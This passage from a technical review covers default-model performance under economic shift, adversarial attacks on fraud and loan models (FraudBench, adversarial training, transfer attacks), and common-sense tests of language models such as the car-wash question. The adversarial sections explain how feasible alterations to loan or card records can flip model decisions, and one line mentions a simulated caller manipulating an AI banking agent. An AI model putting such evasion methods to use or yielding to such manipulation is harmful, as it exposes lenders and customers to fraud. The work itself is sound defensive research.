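| Economic series as columns | +0.017 | −0.002 |
| Calendar time, adjusting how history accumulates | +0.013 to +0.015 | −0.046 to −0.021 |
| Economic series, adjusting how history accumulates | +0.014 | +0.015 to +0.021 |

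The calendar row is a control for whether any variable that changes over time could produce the gain. Using the date made the results much worse, because the model extended a trend from the boom into years when risk first peaked and then fell. Another control used the same setup with no outside series, and it had almost no effect on the results for the crisis loans. The economic information therefore seems to matter, as does the way the model receives it.

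A national statistic can improve a ranking, even though everyone faces the same unemployment rate in a given month, because the test pools loans from different years. If half the loans come from a year in which 10% default and half from a year in which 2% do, a model given only the year would have an AUC of 0.68. Tan's model appears to improve its ranking this way, by raising the scores of whole groups of loans that face a worse economy. When he replaced the national house price index with state-level prices, he found no reliable improvement in ranking borrowers within the same cohort.

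Tan calls this a transfer of calibration between cohorts. A lender could get a similar result by recalibrating its model, but only after seeing the defaults, about two years too late. For a lender choosing among this month's applicants, the benefit is mostly a better estimate of their risk as a group, and it does little to help the lender tell them apart.

### How much the result can bear

Before fitting the models, Tan recorded each design and the result that would count as success in a version-controlled file. This internal pre-registration makes it harder to change the goal after seeing the data, though he didn't file the plans with an outside registry. It also leaves a record of failures. He recorded his first Fannie Mae design at 03:57 on 6 July 2026. After that design and a revision had both failed, he recorded the design with the economic series at 16:01 the same day.

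Someone who keeps trying new designs may eventually succeed by luck, so the replication on Freddie Mac's loans is better evidence. Tan set its rules before running it and required a clear gain in each of five training runs. The gains in the five runs ranged from 0.006 to 0.013, smaller than on Fannie Mae's loans. A version in which the new scores replaced the hand-designed summaries instead of supplementing them had worked on Fannie Mae's loans but failed on Freddie Mac's. The two companies' borrowers went through the same crisis, so the replication can't show that the method would work in a different one.

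Even the Fannie Mae gain depended on averaging five final models in each run. Single models ranged from a loss of 0.011 to a gain of 0.018. Ending the training data in 2004 or 2006 instead of 2005 cut the gain to between 0.004 and 0.012.

An increase of 0.006 to 0.013 means that, of every thousand pairs of a defaulter and a good payer, the model puts 6 to 13 more in the right order. Tan also calculated that, with the larger Fannie Mae gain, a lender that accepted the safest 80% of the crisis loans would avoid 9 to 21 of about 160 defaults per 10,000 accepted loans. If it accepted 90%, the benefit might vanish. These figures pool three years of loans, so some of the benefit probably comes from accepting fewer loans from the worst year. A lender that accepted the safest 80% of applicants every month wouldn't get that part of the benefit.

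The adjustment also narrowed the AUC gap between ordinary and crisis performance only slightly, from about 0.028 to 0.025, because it raised AUC almost as much on randomly held-out loans.

### Payment holidays and unreliable labels

In August 2020 the Bank of England surveyed banks about their use of machine learning, and about 35% said the pandemic had hurt their models' performance. Bholat, Gharbawi and Thew (2020), who reported the results in *The impact of Covid on machine learning and data science*, thought the likely reason was large economic changes, including rising unemployment and widespread mortgage payment holidays, which forced banks to recalibrate their models.

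According to the Bank of England's *How has Covid affected the performance of machine learning models* (2021), the survey covered 26 banks, which together held around 88% of British bank assets. The 35% is therefore about nine banks. The answers distinguished only small effects from large ones and covered all uses of machine learning, not just lending. They were also given five months into the pandemic, when many banks probably had few loan outcomes with which to check a default model. The survey is a useful record of what banks noticed at the time, but it can't show how badly default models failed.

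Payment holidays change what a recorded default means, a problem that recalibration may not solve. If the lender records paused payments as made, a borrower who has lost her job may appear up to date. If it records them as missed, a borrower who took the pause but could have kept paying may appear three months behind. A model trained on such labels learns to misjudge risk, and a test that uses them may count a correct prediction as an error. A lender that recalibrates to a falling rate of recorded defaults could lower its risk estimates just as more borrowers get into trouble.

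Tan repeated his experiment, training on loans from 2015 and 2016 and testing on loans from 2020 and 2021. He left out the years between because their outcome periods spanned the start of America's payment-holiday scheme. Unemployment jumped to 14.8% and fell back within months, while house prices boomed. The recorded default rate changed little. It was 0.83% to 0.89% in the training years, 0.68% for loans from 2020 and 1.00% for those from 2021. Codes for payment holidays and similar arrangements appeared in the histories of 7.2% of loans from early 2020, but only about 0.5% of those from 2021. Tan made no assumption about whether the scheme had raised or lowered recorded defaults.

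On Fannie Mae's loans, adjusting history for the economy raised AUC by 0.004 to 0.005, a quarter to a third of the gain during the crisis. On Freddie Mac's loans, the gain was 0.001 to 0.002, too small to distinguish from zero. The shock may never have shown up in recorded defaults, leaving the adjustment little to correct. Unreliable labels could also have hidden a real benefit, and the data can't distinguish between these explanations.

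A lender might also fear that a model could have treated 14.8% unemployment as a sign of mass default and raised everyone's predicted risk together, an error that AUC can't detect.

### What a random split conceals

A random split rules out all three kinds of shift, because $P(X,Y)$ is the same for the training and test loans, apart from chance. When the loans run from 2004 to 2010, a model tested on some of the 2007 loans has already learned from defaults on other 2007 loans, which no lender could have known about in 2006.

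Testing on randomly held-out loans can also favour the wrong model. In Tan's experiment, adding the economic series as columns gave the highest score on such a test, but it was one of the changes that made the crisis predictions worse. When the training data includes loans from every year, an unemployment rate can identify the year, so the model can base its predictions on how that year's other loans turned out. Rubachev and colleagues suspected that boosted trees did well on random splits of their industrial datasets partly by using similar clues about time.

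Testing on a random split can greatly exaggerate an improvement, even in calm years. When Tan trained on loans from 2015 and tested on loans from 2017, adjusting for the economy raised AUC by about 0.005. On a random split of loans from the same period, the adjustment appeared to raise AUC by 0.053 to 0.055, more than ten times as much.

Sometimes a random split hides very little about how a model will perform on later borrowers. In *A Functional Representation of Credit Behavior for Probability of Default Modeling*, researchers working with the Danish lender Nykredit randomly split 129,789 borrowers from 2017 to 2019 into groups for building and testing three models. They then applied the models unchanged to 177,338 borrowers from 2021 to 2024.

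| Model | AUC, random test, 2017–2019 | AUC, later test, 2021–2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Functional logistic regression | 0.900 | 0.890 |
| XGBoost | 0.894 | 0.885 |
| Standard logistic regression | 0.890 | 0.882 |

The random test overstated later performance by less than 0.01 for every model. The functional model uses the full path of a borrower's finances instead of monthly averages:

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = \alpha + \int \beta(s)\,X(s)\,ds.$$

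Here $p$ is the probability of default within a year, $X(s)$ is a quantity such as available funds at time $s$, and $\beta(s)$ is the weight the model has learned for that time. The actual model adds up three such terms. For available funds, the weight is positive three months back and negative at the end, so a borrower whose funds have fallen to a given level gets a higher predicted risk than one whose funds have risen to it. A snapshot misses this distinction between Ben and Ana, and Tan's monotonicity rule would forbid it. Most of the model's advantage over standard logistic regression came from daily detail. When the researchers gave it only month-end figures, its AUC on the random test fell from 0.900 to 0.892.

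The study also reports Brier scores, the average squared gap between the predicted probability and the outcome, where lower is better. Unlike AUC, the Brier score depends on the size of the predictions. In a toy example in *Calibration of Machine Learning Classifiers for Probability of Default Modelling* (2017), halving every prediction worsened the score from 0.17 to 0.26.

The Brier score of Nykredit's functional model improved from 0.0076 to 0.0062 on the later borrowers, even though its ranking of borrowers, measured by AUC, got slightly worse. A fall in defaults could explain the whole improvement, even if the model's probabilities became no more accurate, because a model that gives everyone the average risk scores about 0.008 when 0.8% of borrowers default and about 0.006 when 0.6% do. The later data begin in January 2021, after the first shock of the pandemic. The small drop in AUC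 is therefore encouraging evidence about ordinary change over several years, but the Nykredit models have not been tested on anything like the rise in defaults among American loans from 2007.

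## Adversarial tests of fraud and loan models

A loan applicant or a thief with a stolen card can change a model's inputs on purpose. An adversarial test estimates how much damage such changes could do. Researchers developed most of these testing methods for image-recognition models. By 2018 they had shown that small changes to what borrowers reported about themselves could alter the grade a model gave their loans, and that a suitable training method made models more resistant.

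### Why a loan record is not a photograph

Suppose a lender declines anyone whose predicted risk of default is above 20%. Its model adds up four inputs, each measured in standard deviations from the average, to get the logarithm of the odds of default.

| Input | Change in log-odds when the input rises by one standard deviation | Who controls it |
|---|---|---|
| Stated income | −0.5 | Applicant |
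| Loan amount requested | +0.3 | Applicant |
| Recent missed payments | +0.7 | Credit bureau |
| Share of credit limits in use | +0.5 | Credit bureau |

One applicant has log-odds of −1.30, a risk of 21.4%. The tester may move each input by up to 0.1 standard deviations, so he raises the income and lowers the other three inputs by that amount. Each change lowers the log-odds by at most 0.07, but together they lower them by 0.1 × (0.5 + 0.3 + 0.7 + 0.5) = 0.2. The risk drops to 18.2%, and the model approves the loan.

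In a neural network, the effect of each input varies from one record to the next. The tester therefore calculates the effects for the current record, changes the record slightly, recalculates and repeats.

Adversarial tests work well on photographs. Every pixel is a brightness value on the same scale, someone who controls the photograph can change any pixel, and making one slightly brighter still leaves a valid picture. A person can also check that an altered photograph of a cat still shows a cat.

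Testers can change financial records in fewer ways. A payment amount must stay positive. Models usually store a category as a row of zeros with a single 1, and small changes to those numbers can produce an impossible card that is 90% Visa and 10% Mastercard. A loan applicant also can't edit a credit bureau's file. If the tester in the example may change only the income and the loan amount, the risk falls to 20.1% and the lender still declines the loan.

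Some fields are linked by arithmetic. A loan of $L$ at a monthly interest rate $r$ over $n$ months has an instalment of

$$L\,\frac{r(1+r)^n}{(1+r)^n-1}.$$

A $10,000 loan at 1% a month over 36 months has a monthly instalment of $332.14. If a tester lowers the rate to 0.9% and changes nothing else, the record is invalid, because the instalment should be $326.44. A lender's software could reject the record before the model scored it. A feasible attack has to leave a valid record and change only fields that the attacker could change.

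It's also harder to know whether changing an input has changed the correct answer. An applicant who overstates her income by $6,000 is no more likely to repay. But an applicant who asks for $9,200 instead of $10,000 will owe less, so a model that approves her may be right.

### FraudBench

The benchmark *FraudBench* (Zeng, Bi and colleagues, August 2026) examines how much these limits change a test's result by running the same attacks on the same models with different rules about what counts as a success. *TabularBench* (2024) had already tested neural networks on tables of records with constraints. FraudBench concentrates on finance and adds models built from decision trees, which banks commonly use.

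| Dataset | Records | Fraud or default | Rules for a valid record |
|---|---|---|---|
| CCFD, European card payments | 284,807 | 0.17% | None, because the fields are anonymised |
| IEEE-CIS, online payments | 590,540 | 3.5% | One category per field, no negative amounts or counts |
| Lending Club, loans | 1,340,968 | 20.0% | Instalment formula, no more open accounts than total accounts, one loan term |
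| Sparkov, simulated card payments | 1,296,675 | 0.6% | One category per field, amounts and locations within range |

TensorFlow's tutorial also uses the first dataset, CCFD. To save computing time, Zeng and colleagues took a tenth of each dataset and tested on a fifth of that. This left about 26,800 test loans from Lending Club but only about ten frauds from CCFD, so the CCFD results vary widely between runs.

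The tests covered a small neural network, XGBoost, and an ensemble that averages the predictions of those two and a logistic regression. The main attack, CAPGD, takes ten steps using full knowledge of the neural network. XGBoost doesn't supply the gradients that CAPGD follows, so the tests also used Square Attack, which tries random changes and keeps those that work. A third attack, HopSkipJump, needs only the model's decisions, but it's slow and the tests used it on only some of the data.

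No input could change by more than 0.1 standard deviations. That is about $6,200 in yearly income or $840 in loan amount in a sample of Lending Club loans described in *Adversarial Training for Tabular Credit Scoring* (Niewzwaag, Veth and colleagues, 2026).

The benchmark has three protocols:

- **No constraints.** The attack may change any field in any way.
- **Filtering afterwards.** The same attack runs, and a checker then discards the invalid records.
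- **Constraints built in.** The program repairs the record after every step, for instance by recalculating the instalment. A stricter version also freezes the fields an attacker couldn't change.

The table shows the results of CAPGD on the undefended neural network. The first number is the area under the precision-recall curve, which is roughly the model's average precision. The second is the number of valid records on which the attack changed the model's decision, averaged over three runs.

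| Protocol | Lending Club | IEEE-CIS | Sparkov |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 0.308 | 0.433 | 0.626 |
| No constraints | 0.105 / 3.7 | 0.075 / 0 | 0.005 / 0 |
| Filtering afterwards | 0.306 / 3.7 | 0.433 / 0 | 0.626 / 0 |
| Built in, any field | 0.105 / 2,071.0 | 0.079 / 93.7 | 0.440 / 17.0 |
| Built in, attacker's fields only | 0.105 / 2,832.3 | 0.412 / 4.3 | 0.501 / 13.0 |

On the Lending Club data, testing found 3.7 successful attacks when the constraints were applied as a filter afterwards and 2,832.3 when they were built into the attack, with the same model and the same size of alteration. A lender that only filtered afterwards might conclude that its model was safe.

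The unconstrained attack changes the loan amount, the rate and the instalment separately, so the three almost never satisfy the formula that links them, and only about 0.1% of the altered records are valid. Filtering out invalid records therefore measures how often an attacker who ignores the rules satisfies them by chance. A real applicant's record satisfies the formula because the lender's software calculates the instalment from the loan she requests.

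The attack was about equally powerful in each case, with average precision falling to 0.105 whether or not the constraints applied. Judging by the reported success rates, it changed about 2,830 decisions in both built-in versions, which differed only in how many of those records were valid. Recalculating the instalment made 73% of them valid. Freezing the fields the attacker was forbidden to change was a stricter limit, but it produced more successes because it made all of them valid, probably by stopping the attack from pushing the number of open accounts above the total.

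A score of 0.105 means the attack had almost completely reversed the model's ranking. When 20% of loans default, a random ranking scores about 0.20 and the worst possible ranking about 0.11. Before the attack, the model had been only modestly better than chance.

The count of 2,832.3, however, includes every changed decision. Some of the successes may be cases where the attack made a good borrower look risky, which no applicant would want. The number of bad loans that dishonest applicants could get approved may therefore be considerably smaller.

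On the IEEE-CIS payments, limits on the attacker had the opposite effect. Repairing the categories raised the number of valid successes from 0 to 93.7, but freezing the forbidden fields cut it to 4.3 and restored average precision almost to its original level. The neural network apparently relied on fields that the payment company controls, such as internal risk measures. The applicant in the four-input example failed for the same reason, because most of the weight was on the bureau's records. An attacker's success depends on how many of the fields a model relies on are ones the attacker can change.

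The figure of 4.3 may still be too reassuring. With a limit of 0.1, the 1 that marks a category can fall only to 0.9 and the zeros can rise only to 0.1, so the repair step always restores the original category. The attack can therefore never change the card type, which a thief with several stolen cards could do easily.

On CCFD, average precision fell from 0.683 to 0.598 and no decisions changed. Filtering made no difference, because there were no rules to break.

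### Model families and defences

The protocol also affected which model looked most robust. The table gives average precision under Square Attack, first without constraints and then after filtering.

| Dataset | Neural network | XGBoost | Ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|
| IEEE-CIS | 0.109 / 0.432 | 0.037 / 0.548 | 0.063 / 0.516 |
| Lending Club | 0.121 / 0.305 | 0.179 / 0.360 | 0.139 / 0.367 |
| Sparkov | 0.003 / 0.625 | 0.109 / 0.678 | 0.074 / 0.507 |
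| CCFD | 0.651 / 0.651 | 0.774 / 0.774 | 0.728 / 0.728 |

On IEEE-CIS, the neural network is the best of the three models without constraints and the worst after filtering. On Lending Club, XGBoost is the best without constraints and the ensemble is the best after filtering. But the filtered scores may be a poor measure of robustness. On the three datasets with constraints, the neural network's filtered scores are within 0.003 of its scores with no attack, so ranking the models by filtered scores is probably close to ranking them by ordinary performance.

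Zeng and colleagues ran Square Attack in only two settings, without constraints and with filtering, so the results don't show how a bank using XGBoost would fare against an attacker who keeps to the constraints. A good score against one attack may also only mean that the attack was weak. On CCFD, XGBoost scored 0.774 under Square Attack but 0.002 under HopSkipJump. The alterations may not have been the same size, though, because HopSkipJump normally looks for the smallest change that works instead of staying within a fixed limit.

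The researchers then tested three defences. Adversarial training adds altered records with their correct labels to the training data. Input validation clips any value more than three standard deviations from the average back to that limit. The third defence replaces the neural network with the ensemble. The table gives average precision under the CAPGD attack with built-in constraints and changes limited to the attacker's fields, except for CCFD, which has no constraints.

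| Dataset | No defence | Adversarial training | Clipping | Ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lending Club | 0.105 | 0.316 | 0.105 | 0.108 |
| IEEE-CIS | 0.412 | 0.453 | 0.367 | 0.030 |
| Sparkov | 0.501 | 0.577 | 0.326 | 0.093 |
| CCFD | 0.598 | 0.580 | 0.572 | 0.794 |

Clipping failed because it changes only values more than 3 standard deviations from the average, and the attack moves a value by at most 0.1. It can therefore affect an altered value only if the original was already at least 2.9 standard deviations from the average. An income moved from 1.0 to 1.1 standard deviations above average, for example, is left as it is. On IEEE-CIS and Sparkov, clipping made results worse, perhaps because an unusually large payment is a sign of fraud and clipping hides how large it was. Checking that fields agree with one another would catch more alterations, but a feasible attack passes those checks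 by definition.

The ensemble did best on CCFD and very badly elsewhere. Its score of 0.030 on IEEE-CIS is surprising, because attacks under the same limits barely harmed the neural network. Combining several models evidently doesn't guarantee safety.

Adversarial training helped on all three datasets with constraints. On Lending Club, the defended model scored higher under attack (0.316) than the undefended model did with no attack (0.308). Training on altered records may have made it a better model, or it may have learned to recognise the attack.

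### When the attack gives the defaulter away

Niewzwaag and colleagues found clear signs of the second explanation. They tested a logistic regression, a neural network and a transformer on about 396,000 Lending Club loans. Their attacks could change income, debt-to-income ratio, card balances and the share of card limits in use. One attack could also change the loan's purpose and the applicant's postcode.

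These attacks assume that applicants have more control over their data than FraudBench assumes, since lenders usually get card balances from a credit bureau. An applicant can pay down a card before applying, but the lower balance is then accurate. The attacks also changed income and the debt-to-income ratio separately, although one determines the other if the debt stays the same. They could change each field by up to a tenth of its full range. For the share of card limits in use, that is several times the change FraudBench allows.

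Before any defence was added, the attacks did moderate damage. Two similar attacks, FGSM and PGD, push every permitted field as far as the limit allows. They lowered the logistic regression's AUC from 0.904 to 0.862 and the share of defaults it caught from 76% to 65%. A third attack, DeepFool, searches for the smallest change that crosses the cutoff. It would seem milder to a lender that monitored only AUC, which fell to 0.870, but it cut the share of defaults caught to 56%, and to 51% for the transformer.

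After adversarial training with FGSM, the transformer had an AUC of 0.980 under that attack, higher than the undefended model's 0.905 on unaltered records. An attack shouldn't make defaults easier to predict, but Niewzwaag and colleagues explain that FGSM and PGD shift the fields by a fixed amount, which the model learns to recognise.

The attack apparently altered only the defaulters' records, since the undefended logistic regression correctly passed 83.9% of good borrowers both before and after it. Any record with the attack's pattern would therefore have belonged to a defaulter, which may explain why recognising the shift was so useful. The defended transformer caught 94% of defaulters with altered records but only 68% of those with unaltered ones.

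Real applicants are unlikely to be so easy to spot, because some people who repay their loans also exaggerate their income, and dishonest applicants don't all exaggerate by the same amount. Training against DeepFool, whose changes vary from record to record, brought a smaller gain. The logistic regression's AUC under that attack rose from 0.870 to 0.904, about the same as on unaltered records. Niewzwaag and colleagues consider this improvement genuine, and it is more believable than the larger gain.

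The defence also carried over poorly to salt-and-pepper noise, a different kind of attack that sets some fields to their highest or lowest values and swaps some categories. Models trained against FGSM or PGD had an AUC of 0.852 to 0.861 under this noise, no better than undefended models. Training on a mixture of all four attacks gave the most balanced results. The transformer trained this way had an AUC of 0.979 under FGSM, 0.917 under DeepFool and 0.875 under the noise.

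The cost on unaltered records was small, at most 0.006 of AUC. The same pattern appeared on loans from Prosper, another lending platform.

### Attacks that transfer between models

Most of these tests assume that the attacker knows the model. Keeping a model secret offers less protection if an attack designed for one model also works on another. Fok, Zeng and colleagues (2025) tested this on the CCFD card payments in *Foe for Fraud*. They altered frauds that a logistic regression had caught, which cut its recall from 0.92 to 0.56. They then ran the 36 altered frauds that the regression missed through a random forest trained on the same data, which missed 34 of them. In the money-laundering simulations, edits guided by a tree model had also worked against a graph neural network.

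A thief probably couldn't make these alterations. To protect customers' privacy, CCFD's publishers replaced all fields except time and amount with 28 mathematical blends of the originals. The attack moved every blend by 2.2, so in one record a value of −0.15 became −2.35. Nobody outside the original project can tell which real payment, if any, would produce such a record. The attack also moved the time and the amount by 2.2, but this only changed a payment of 19.73 to 17.53, so nearly all the effect must have come from the blends, which customers never see.

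Both models had also learned from the same data. An attacker who had to build a substitute model from other data would probably do worse. The result shows that two very different kinds of model can share a weakness, but it doesn't show how often a feasible attack on a bank's private model would succeed.

### Attacks in calm and turbulent markets

In *Conditional Adversarial Fragility in Financial Machine Learning under Macroeconomic Stress*, Baviskar (December 2025) questioned whether a bank that tests its model in a quiet year can assume the result will hold in a bad one. Baviskar divided Lending Club loans from 2014 and 2015 by the VIX, an index of how much investors expect share prices to swing. The calm group (a VIX below 15) had 166,027 loans and the stressed group (above 20) had 100,976. Baviskar excluded the loans in between, trained a separate LightGBM model for each group, and attacked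 2,000 test loans from each.

| | Calm | Stress |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy before the attack | 99.85% | 99.70% |
| AUC before the attack | 1.0000 | 1.0000 |
| AUC after the attack | 0.9554 | 0.9123 |
| Fall in AUC | 0.0446 | 0.0877 |
| Accuracy after the attack | 59.40% | 61.55% |
| Expected loss per loan, before and after | $157 / $491 | $162 / $482 |

The models performed almost equally well before the attack, but AUC fell 1.97 times as much for the stressed loans. Baviskar suggests that in turbulent periods more borrowers score close to the cutoff, so a small change is more likely to alter the decision.

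The evidence for this is weak. No lender can predict default perfectly from an application, so an AUC of 1.0000 probably means that the inputs included facts recorded after the loan had gone bad. Attacking a model with such inputs may reveal little about models without them. In *Adversarial Robustness in Financial Machine Learning* (2025), Baviskar reported a more believable AUC of 0.735 for a credit model, which fell to 0.658 under an attack with half the limit.

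The other measures don't show that stress made the attack worse, since accuracy and expected loss both deteriorated slightly more in the calm group. The study calculates expected loss from the model's own predictions, so it would have fallen if the attack had made bad borrowers look safe, but it tripled. In the calm group, the attacked model misclassified 41% of loans although only 17% defaulted, so most of its errors were rejections of good borrowers. The study also doesn't limit the attack to fields that an applicant controls.

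Baviskar also reports that, with a cutoff that flags half the loans, the attack raised the share of missed defaults about three times as much under stress. With stricter cutoffs, the two groups were nearly equal. These figures are hard to trust. A lender that flags the riskiest 10% of loans when 17.4% default must miss at least 43% of the defaults, but the study reports that only 2.9% were missed before the attack.

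The attack method adds further doubt because LightGBM's decision trees change their predictions only when an input crosses a threshold. Baviskar estimated the effect of each input by moving it by 0.0001, which is usually too little to cross one. The attack could therefore have worked better on one model because more thresholds happened to lie close to its test loans. The stressed model was also trained on about 40% fewer loans, which might have made it more fragile.

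Share prices fell sharply at times in 2014 and 2015, but there was no American recession. The default rate was 17.4% in the calm group and 18.2% in the stressed one, a much smaller difference than the rise from 1.3% to 9.8% in Tan's mortgage data. The idea is still worth testing, because a recession may both give more applicants a reason to exaggerate and make a model's predictions less reliable. A better test would use inputs available on the application date, loans from a real crisis and a feasible attack.

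### Records with a history

FraudBench treats each record as a fixed row. Its program changes a payment or a loan application and leaves the rest of the data alone, so it doesn't test whether an attacker could exploit the way a model accumulates history. It also can't represent laundering schemes spread over many payments, or false news aimed at trading agents, in which every individual record may be valid.

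Fraud models often use totals and counts of earlier payments, which make rows of data depend on one another. Suppose a card's payments over the past hour total $1,200, including a current payment of $100. If the thief lowers that payment to $50, the hourly total must fall to $1,150. A count of payments in the past day is harder to alter. To raise it from 5 to 12, the thief would have to make or move seven other payments, each of which changes further totals. An attack that edits the count directly may produce an impossible payment history.

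*Adversarial training for tabular data with attack propagation* (Melo, Bravo and colleagues, 2023) describes a test that updates the totals after each change. The researchers, most of whom worked at the fraud-detection software company Feedzai, asked fraud experts what each change would cost a criminal. On a scale where making every change to the fullest extent scores 100, disguising an internet connection scores 3, changing the amount scores up to 26, and switching to a completely different stolen card scores 49. FraudBench applies the same limit of 0.1 standard deviations whatever a change would cost a criminal.

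Switching cards is expensive but powerful because it resets the card's history. The count of recent payments goes back to one, and a model that relies on the card's past has no history to use. Melo and colleagues found that moderate attacks lowered their model's performance by about 30%, while very aggressive ones made it no better than guessing. Adversarial training prevented most of this damage but lowered performance by 4% to 7% when there was no attack.

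Using a long account history can make a model harder to fool. Ben, whose card balance has risen to $4,000, could borrow $3,000 from a friend and pay the card down just before he applies. A model that uses only the current balance would then treat him as owing $1,000, but the payment would lower his 24-month average by only $125. He can't change the earlier statements, so he would have to keep the balance low for months to bring the average down much.

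That protection depends on how much weight the model gives to past data. Fursov, Morozov and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Attacks on Deep Models for Financial Transaction Records*, attacked neural networks that read a customer's full card transaction history. In their most realistic tests, the attacker could only add transactions at the end, chosen using a substitute model trained on other customers. One of the networks predicted loan defaults from an average of 268 transactions per customer. Adding six transactions changed its prediction for 56% of customers, either from default to no default or the reverse. When the substitute had a different design from the target, the attack changed the prediction for 36%.

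Fursov and colleagues suspect that networks which read transactions in order give the most weight to the latest ones. If so, a model with years of history can still behave much like a snapshot model when someone tampers with the most recent transactions. In a separate test on a network that predicted customers' ages, the size of the added purchase made little difference, so such an attack need not cost much.

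The added transactions were easy to detect, however. The attack kept choosing the same few types of merchant, and on the default data a second network trained to spot it was almost always right. The attacks that best avoided detection replaced transactions in the middle of the history, which a bank's customer can't do. But the detector was trained on examples of the same attack, so it may not recognise different ones, the same weakness as in the transformer that learned to recognise a fixed shift.

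All of these studies tested models outside the systems that surround them in a bank. In *When AI Meets Wall Street*, a survey of attacks on financial AI, Zeng, Zhao and colleagues (2026) note that researchers still test many defences on simplified benchmarks instead of under real operating conditions. A bank may ask for a payslip, call the customer or freeze a card after the third odd payment. Each of these steps makes an attack harder, but a table of records doesn't capture that effect. Attackers can also target these steps. An unrelated benchmark with the same name, *FraudBench* (2026), tests AI agents that handle bank customers' requests. A simulated caller tries to manipulate the agent's judgement about identity and trust, and whether an action is safe depends on the whole conversation, not just the latest message.

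## The car-wash question and tests of common sense

A language model can fail on an honest question as well as on an attempt to mislead it, such as an applicant exaggerating her income. In February 2026, a Mastodon user told four AI assistants that he wanted to wash his car and that the car wash was 50 metres away, then asked whether he should walk or drive. All four told him to walk, as Jo (2026) recounts in *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality*. Their answer ignored the hidden constraint that he needed to bring the car.

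Within days Wunderlich, writing for the software company Opper, published *Car Wash Test on 53 leading AI models*. Each model had to choose "walk" or "drive" and give a reason. On the first try, 11 of the 53 correctly chose "drive". When Wunderlich asked each model ten more times, five were right every time, 33 were never right, and the other 15 varied. The usual reason given for walking was that the distance is short and walking saves fuel.

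Some models gave the right answer for bad reasons. Two from the search company Perplexity answered "drive" on the grounds that walking burns calories and that producing the food to replace them pollutes more than driving 50 metres. In the ten repeat runs, one of them, Sonar, gave the same argument about food but answered "walk" every time.

Opper also had a survey company put the choice to 10,000 people, and 71.5% said "drive". Only seven of the 53 models did better. Some participants may have clicked without reading: if 57% of them had clicked at random and everyone else had chosen "drive", the result would have been the same. Others may have taken the question as a hint that walking would work, and so supposed that the car was already at the car wash. Commenters on Hacker News (2026), a technology forum, suspected a flaw in either the survey or the question. *The Car Wash Test*, an essay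 on the episode, argues that a listener should assume ordinary circumstances unless told otherwise, which here means that the car is with its owner and can be driven. That is a good argument for "drive" as the best answer, but a question that more than a quarter of people answer the other way is a weak basis for judging a model.

A famous question also loses its value as a test, because a model may answer it correctly from published answers and still fail the next question of the same kind. Opper's *I want to wash my car*, a later poll of four newer models, got "walk" from GPT-5.5 and Grok 4.3 and "drive" from Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. In another Opper poll, one model's answer supported "drive" by citing an account of which models pass the test.

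### Earlier tests and SimpleBench

Researchers have long tried to write questions that only common sense can answer. In a Winograd schema, a format from 2012, the meaning of a pronoun depends on background knowledge. In "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it is too big," "it" means the trophy, but changing "big" to "small" makes "it" mean the suitcase. In HellaSwag (2019), a model picks the most sensible ending to a short description, and the test's makers chose wrong endings that fooled the models of the time. In PIQA (2020), a model picks which of two ways of doing a household task would work. Language models reached about 90% on Winograd schemas by 2019 and about 95% on HellaSwag by 2023, close to human scores. These gains came from training on ever more text, not from writing down the missing knowledge as Lenat had planned.

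Scores on SimpleBench have also risen. The benchmark has 213 multiple-choice questions, each with six options, about space, time and social situations, including trick questions. Models answer every question five times, according to Epoch AI's *SimpleBench* page. On SimpleBench's own leaderboard, OpenAI's o1-preview scored 41.7% and Google's later Gemini 3 Pro scored 76.4%. Claude Fable 5 then took the lead with 81.9%, Doroshenko reported. By September 2026, Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 86.6% and GPT-6 Astra Pro 86.5%, both above the human average of 83.7%, according to Tabbit's *SimpleBench* (2026).

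That average comes from nine people who answered 25 questions each. With 225 answers, chance could move it by about five points either way, so the best models have roughly matched people on this test but not clearly beaten them. The standard prompt also includes a hint that someone asking about a car wash wouldn't think to add, which is that the model always picks "the most realistic answer".

### Scoring answers in pairs

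A model can get questions like these right without using the hidden constraint. For example, a model that has learned to answer "drive" whenever someone asks whether to walk or drive will pass the car-wash test, but it will also tell a person to drive 50 metres to buy a gift card.

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Says Walk*, therefore ask each question in two versions. In the active version the constraint applies, as when the user wants to wash the car. In the removed version one fact has changed so that it no longer applies, as when the user wants a gift card from the car wash. Let $p_A$ be the probability that the model gives the cautious answer ("drive") in the active version, and $p_R$ the probability that it gives the same answer in the removed version. Selectivity is the difference:

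$$S = p_A - p_R.$$

Balanced accuracy is the average of the model's accuracy on the two versions. "Drive" is right in the active version and wrong in the removed one, so

$$\text{balanced accuracy} = \tfrac12\big(p_A + (1-p_R)\big) = \frac{1+S}{2}.$$

The usual test asks only active questions and reports $p_A$. Here are the scores of five imaginary models.

| Model | $p_A$, the usual score | $p_R$ | Selectivity | Balanced accuracy |
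|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always says "drive" | 100% | 100% | 0 | 50% |
| Always says "walk" | 0% | 0% | 0 | 50% |
| Tosses a coin | 50% | 50% | 0 | 50% |
| Usually responds to the constraint | 90% | 20% | 0.70 | 85% |
| Always responds to the constraint | 100% | 0% | 1 | 100% |

The model that always answers "drive" gets a perfect score on the usual test but zero for selectivity, which is also what a coin toss scores for selectivity. The usual test ranks it above the model in the fourth row, which gives much better advice.

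Subtracting balanced accuracy from the usual score shows when the usual test is too generous:

$$p_A - \text{balanced accuracy} = \tfrac12\big(p_R - (1-p_A)\big).$$

Here $p_R$ is how often the model applies a constraint that is absent, and $1-p_A$ is how often it misses one that is present. The usual test overstates a model's performance exactly when the model makes the first mistake more often than the second.

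### Moving the car wash further away

Li and colleagues also examined the relative influence of distance and the constraint on the answers of seven open-weight models, whose internal numbers anyone can inspect. They gave each model the question, added a marker for the final answer, and compared the probabilities that the next word would be "walk" or "drive". The score is the logarithm of the ratio of the "walk" probability to the "drive" probability, so it is positive when "walk" is more likely. They repeated this at 14 distances from 10 metres to 100 kilometres, for trips to a car wash and to a coffee shop, where no constraint applies.

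If the constraint alone determined a model's answer, the model would favour driving to the car wash at every distance. The table shows the results for four of the models.

| Model | Score for coffee, 10 m away | Score for car wash, 10 m away | Starts to favour driving for coffee | Starts to favour driving to the car wash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | +26.7 | +12.8 | 10 km | 1 km |
| Qwen3-32B | +8.4 | +4.9 | 5 km | 2 km |
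| GPT-OSS-20B | +4.6 | +2.7 | Not within 100 km | 3 km |
| GPT-OSS-120B | +0.9 | −2.1 | 500 m | 10 m |

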